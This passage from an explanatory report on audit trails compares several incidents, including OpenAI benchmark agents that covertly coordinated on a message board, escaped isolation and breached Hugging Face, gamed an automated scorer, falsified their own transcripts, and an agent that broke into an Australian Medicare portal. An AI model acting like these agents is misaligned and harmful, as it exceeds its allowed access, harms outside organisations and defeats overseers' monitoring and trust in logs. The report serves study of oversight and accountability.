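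OpenAI gave the public a summary but didn't release the records. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly listed planned improvements, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". He welcomed the second, which described how OpenAI builds and tests its updates, and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Readers still don't know who approved the release, what the testers wrote or whether anyone argued for a delay.

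An automatic check for a test report and an approval would have let this update through, because it had both. OpenAI said it would start treating problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it added an early "alpha" testing phase. An audit trail could support the new rule if anyone who overrides a tester's objection had to sign a waiver quoting that objection.

### Ultralytics and LiteLLM

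In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognizing objects in images. They mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software, published an analysis by Seth Larson, *Supply-chain attack analysis: Ultralytics* (2024).

The first two malicious versions came with valid build attestations, which showed that the project's own automated build had produced the files and which version of the source code it had used. That source code didn't contain the mining program, so somebody must have inserted it during the build. The investigators could therefore focus on the build system instead of suspecting a stolen PyPI password or a dishonest maintainer.

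The other two versions had no attestations, which helped to show that the attackers had used a second route. They had uploaded both versions directly, with an old access token that the project had never revoked.

The attestations were very useful to investigators but much less useful as a warning. A user who insisted on a valid attestation would have rejected the last two versions but installed either of the first two. The attestations also couldn't identify the attackers, since they describe the build, not the person who interfered with it.

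In March 2026, attackers used the real publishing credentials of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many different AI models in the same way, to upload two malicious versions to PyPI. The project's maintainers believed the credentials had been stolen through a compromised security scanner in their build pipeline. PyPI's upload record correctly showed that the project's account had published the files, but as with the committee chair's stolen key, the credentials couldn't show who was using them. Comparing the uploads with the project's public source code would have helped, because neither version had a matching release there.

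### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but many found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers from AI safety organizations to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

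OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Its own technical report, which OpenAI published the same day in August, gives these dates:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were using a message board and had forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test and its message board | On-call staff advised that they needn't stop the test |
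| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on the internal server | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In June, someone read a record and traced it to the right test. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the message board meant.

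OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule. Staff on call should pause the activity if a monitor flags dangerous behaviour and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the June alert shows that staff also have to act on the alerts they read.

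Identifying the intruder required both companies' records. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. These matching details linked the two companies' records, as common identifiers would in a shared audit trail.

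### What the agents' messages showed

The early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they already knew a way to produce the expected answers.

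Other data fit the account of impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. The investigators could compare this reasoning, which can be unreliable, with thousands of messages and actions.

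The agents also tampered with the records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain altered entries. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless those logs are separate from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

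### What the outside investigators could see

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

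At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The larger set led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

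Several gaps remained:

- The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.
- A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why.
- They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the rebuilt server.
- Agents had gained administrator access again by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the board but can't exclude it.

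OpenAI also set the scope, asking the researchers to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers say the period began on 26 June, though virtually everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI itself examined training and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one run, but no outsider has confirmed this.

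OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The researchers say they stand by their conclusions, but admit they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US transportation accident investigator has, guaranteed by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation would trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and could take months.

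### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent was working on a question about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

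OpenAI had a record of this run, but apparently nobody read it for weeks. The company learned of the breach in August, during a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It still hadn't told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 5 September, when it called for more transparency about a separate incident in which its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

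OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

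A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on 6 October. He apologized and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). His answer leaves open whether the portal's own logs held no clear trace of the agent or held one that nobody had recognized.

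Reviewing old records is expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 GPUs, at more than US$500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and OpenAI had already notified more than 100 organizations of incidents. Kwon said the company now monitors training runs as they happen, which had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

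In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. These revealed the unopened email and the nine-day delay, and showed that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. They added much more about the government's response than about the agent. Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability, but what is publicly known about how the agent used it still comes mainly from OpenAI.

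### Comparing the five

| Incident | Record | Reader | Someone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt | xAI probably has one, but the public has seen only a statement | xAI | xAI reversed the change; no outside body is known to have examined its log |
| GPT-4o update | Test results and testers' doubts | OpenAI, before the release | OpenAI could have stopped the release but went ahead |
| Ultralytics | Attestations for two of the four malicious versions | Investigators, after the release | PyPI could remove the files, but only once someone had spotted them |
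| Hugging Face | Alerts, messages and transcripts | OpenAI staff, weeks before the attack | Staff could have stopped the tests, but no clear rule told them to |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's record of the run | Nobody until August | The government could act only after OpenAI's email in September |

In the Grok case, the public lacked the change log. If xAI had to show it to a regulator, the regulator could probably find out within a day whose account made the change. More logging would have helped little in the GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases, because people had already seen the warnings. Those cases needed a rule about which warnings stop a release or a test, and someone with a duty to apply it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI first needed someone to read its records, and then a deadline for telling the victim. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

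Hash chains and witnesses protect best against a manager secretly rewriting a log afterwards, but there is no public evidence that this happened in any of these cases. The agents that falsified their transcripts did so as they worked, and a hash chain would have preserved the false entries.

Five chosen cases can't measure how often audit trails work. All five became public because somebody noticed a problem, so they probably underrepresent failures that left no record. OpenAI (2026) reports that a configuration error in November 2025 stopped part of its service from sending events to customers' audit logs. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI learned of the gap only when customers complained in February.
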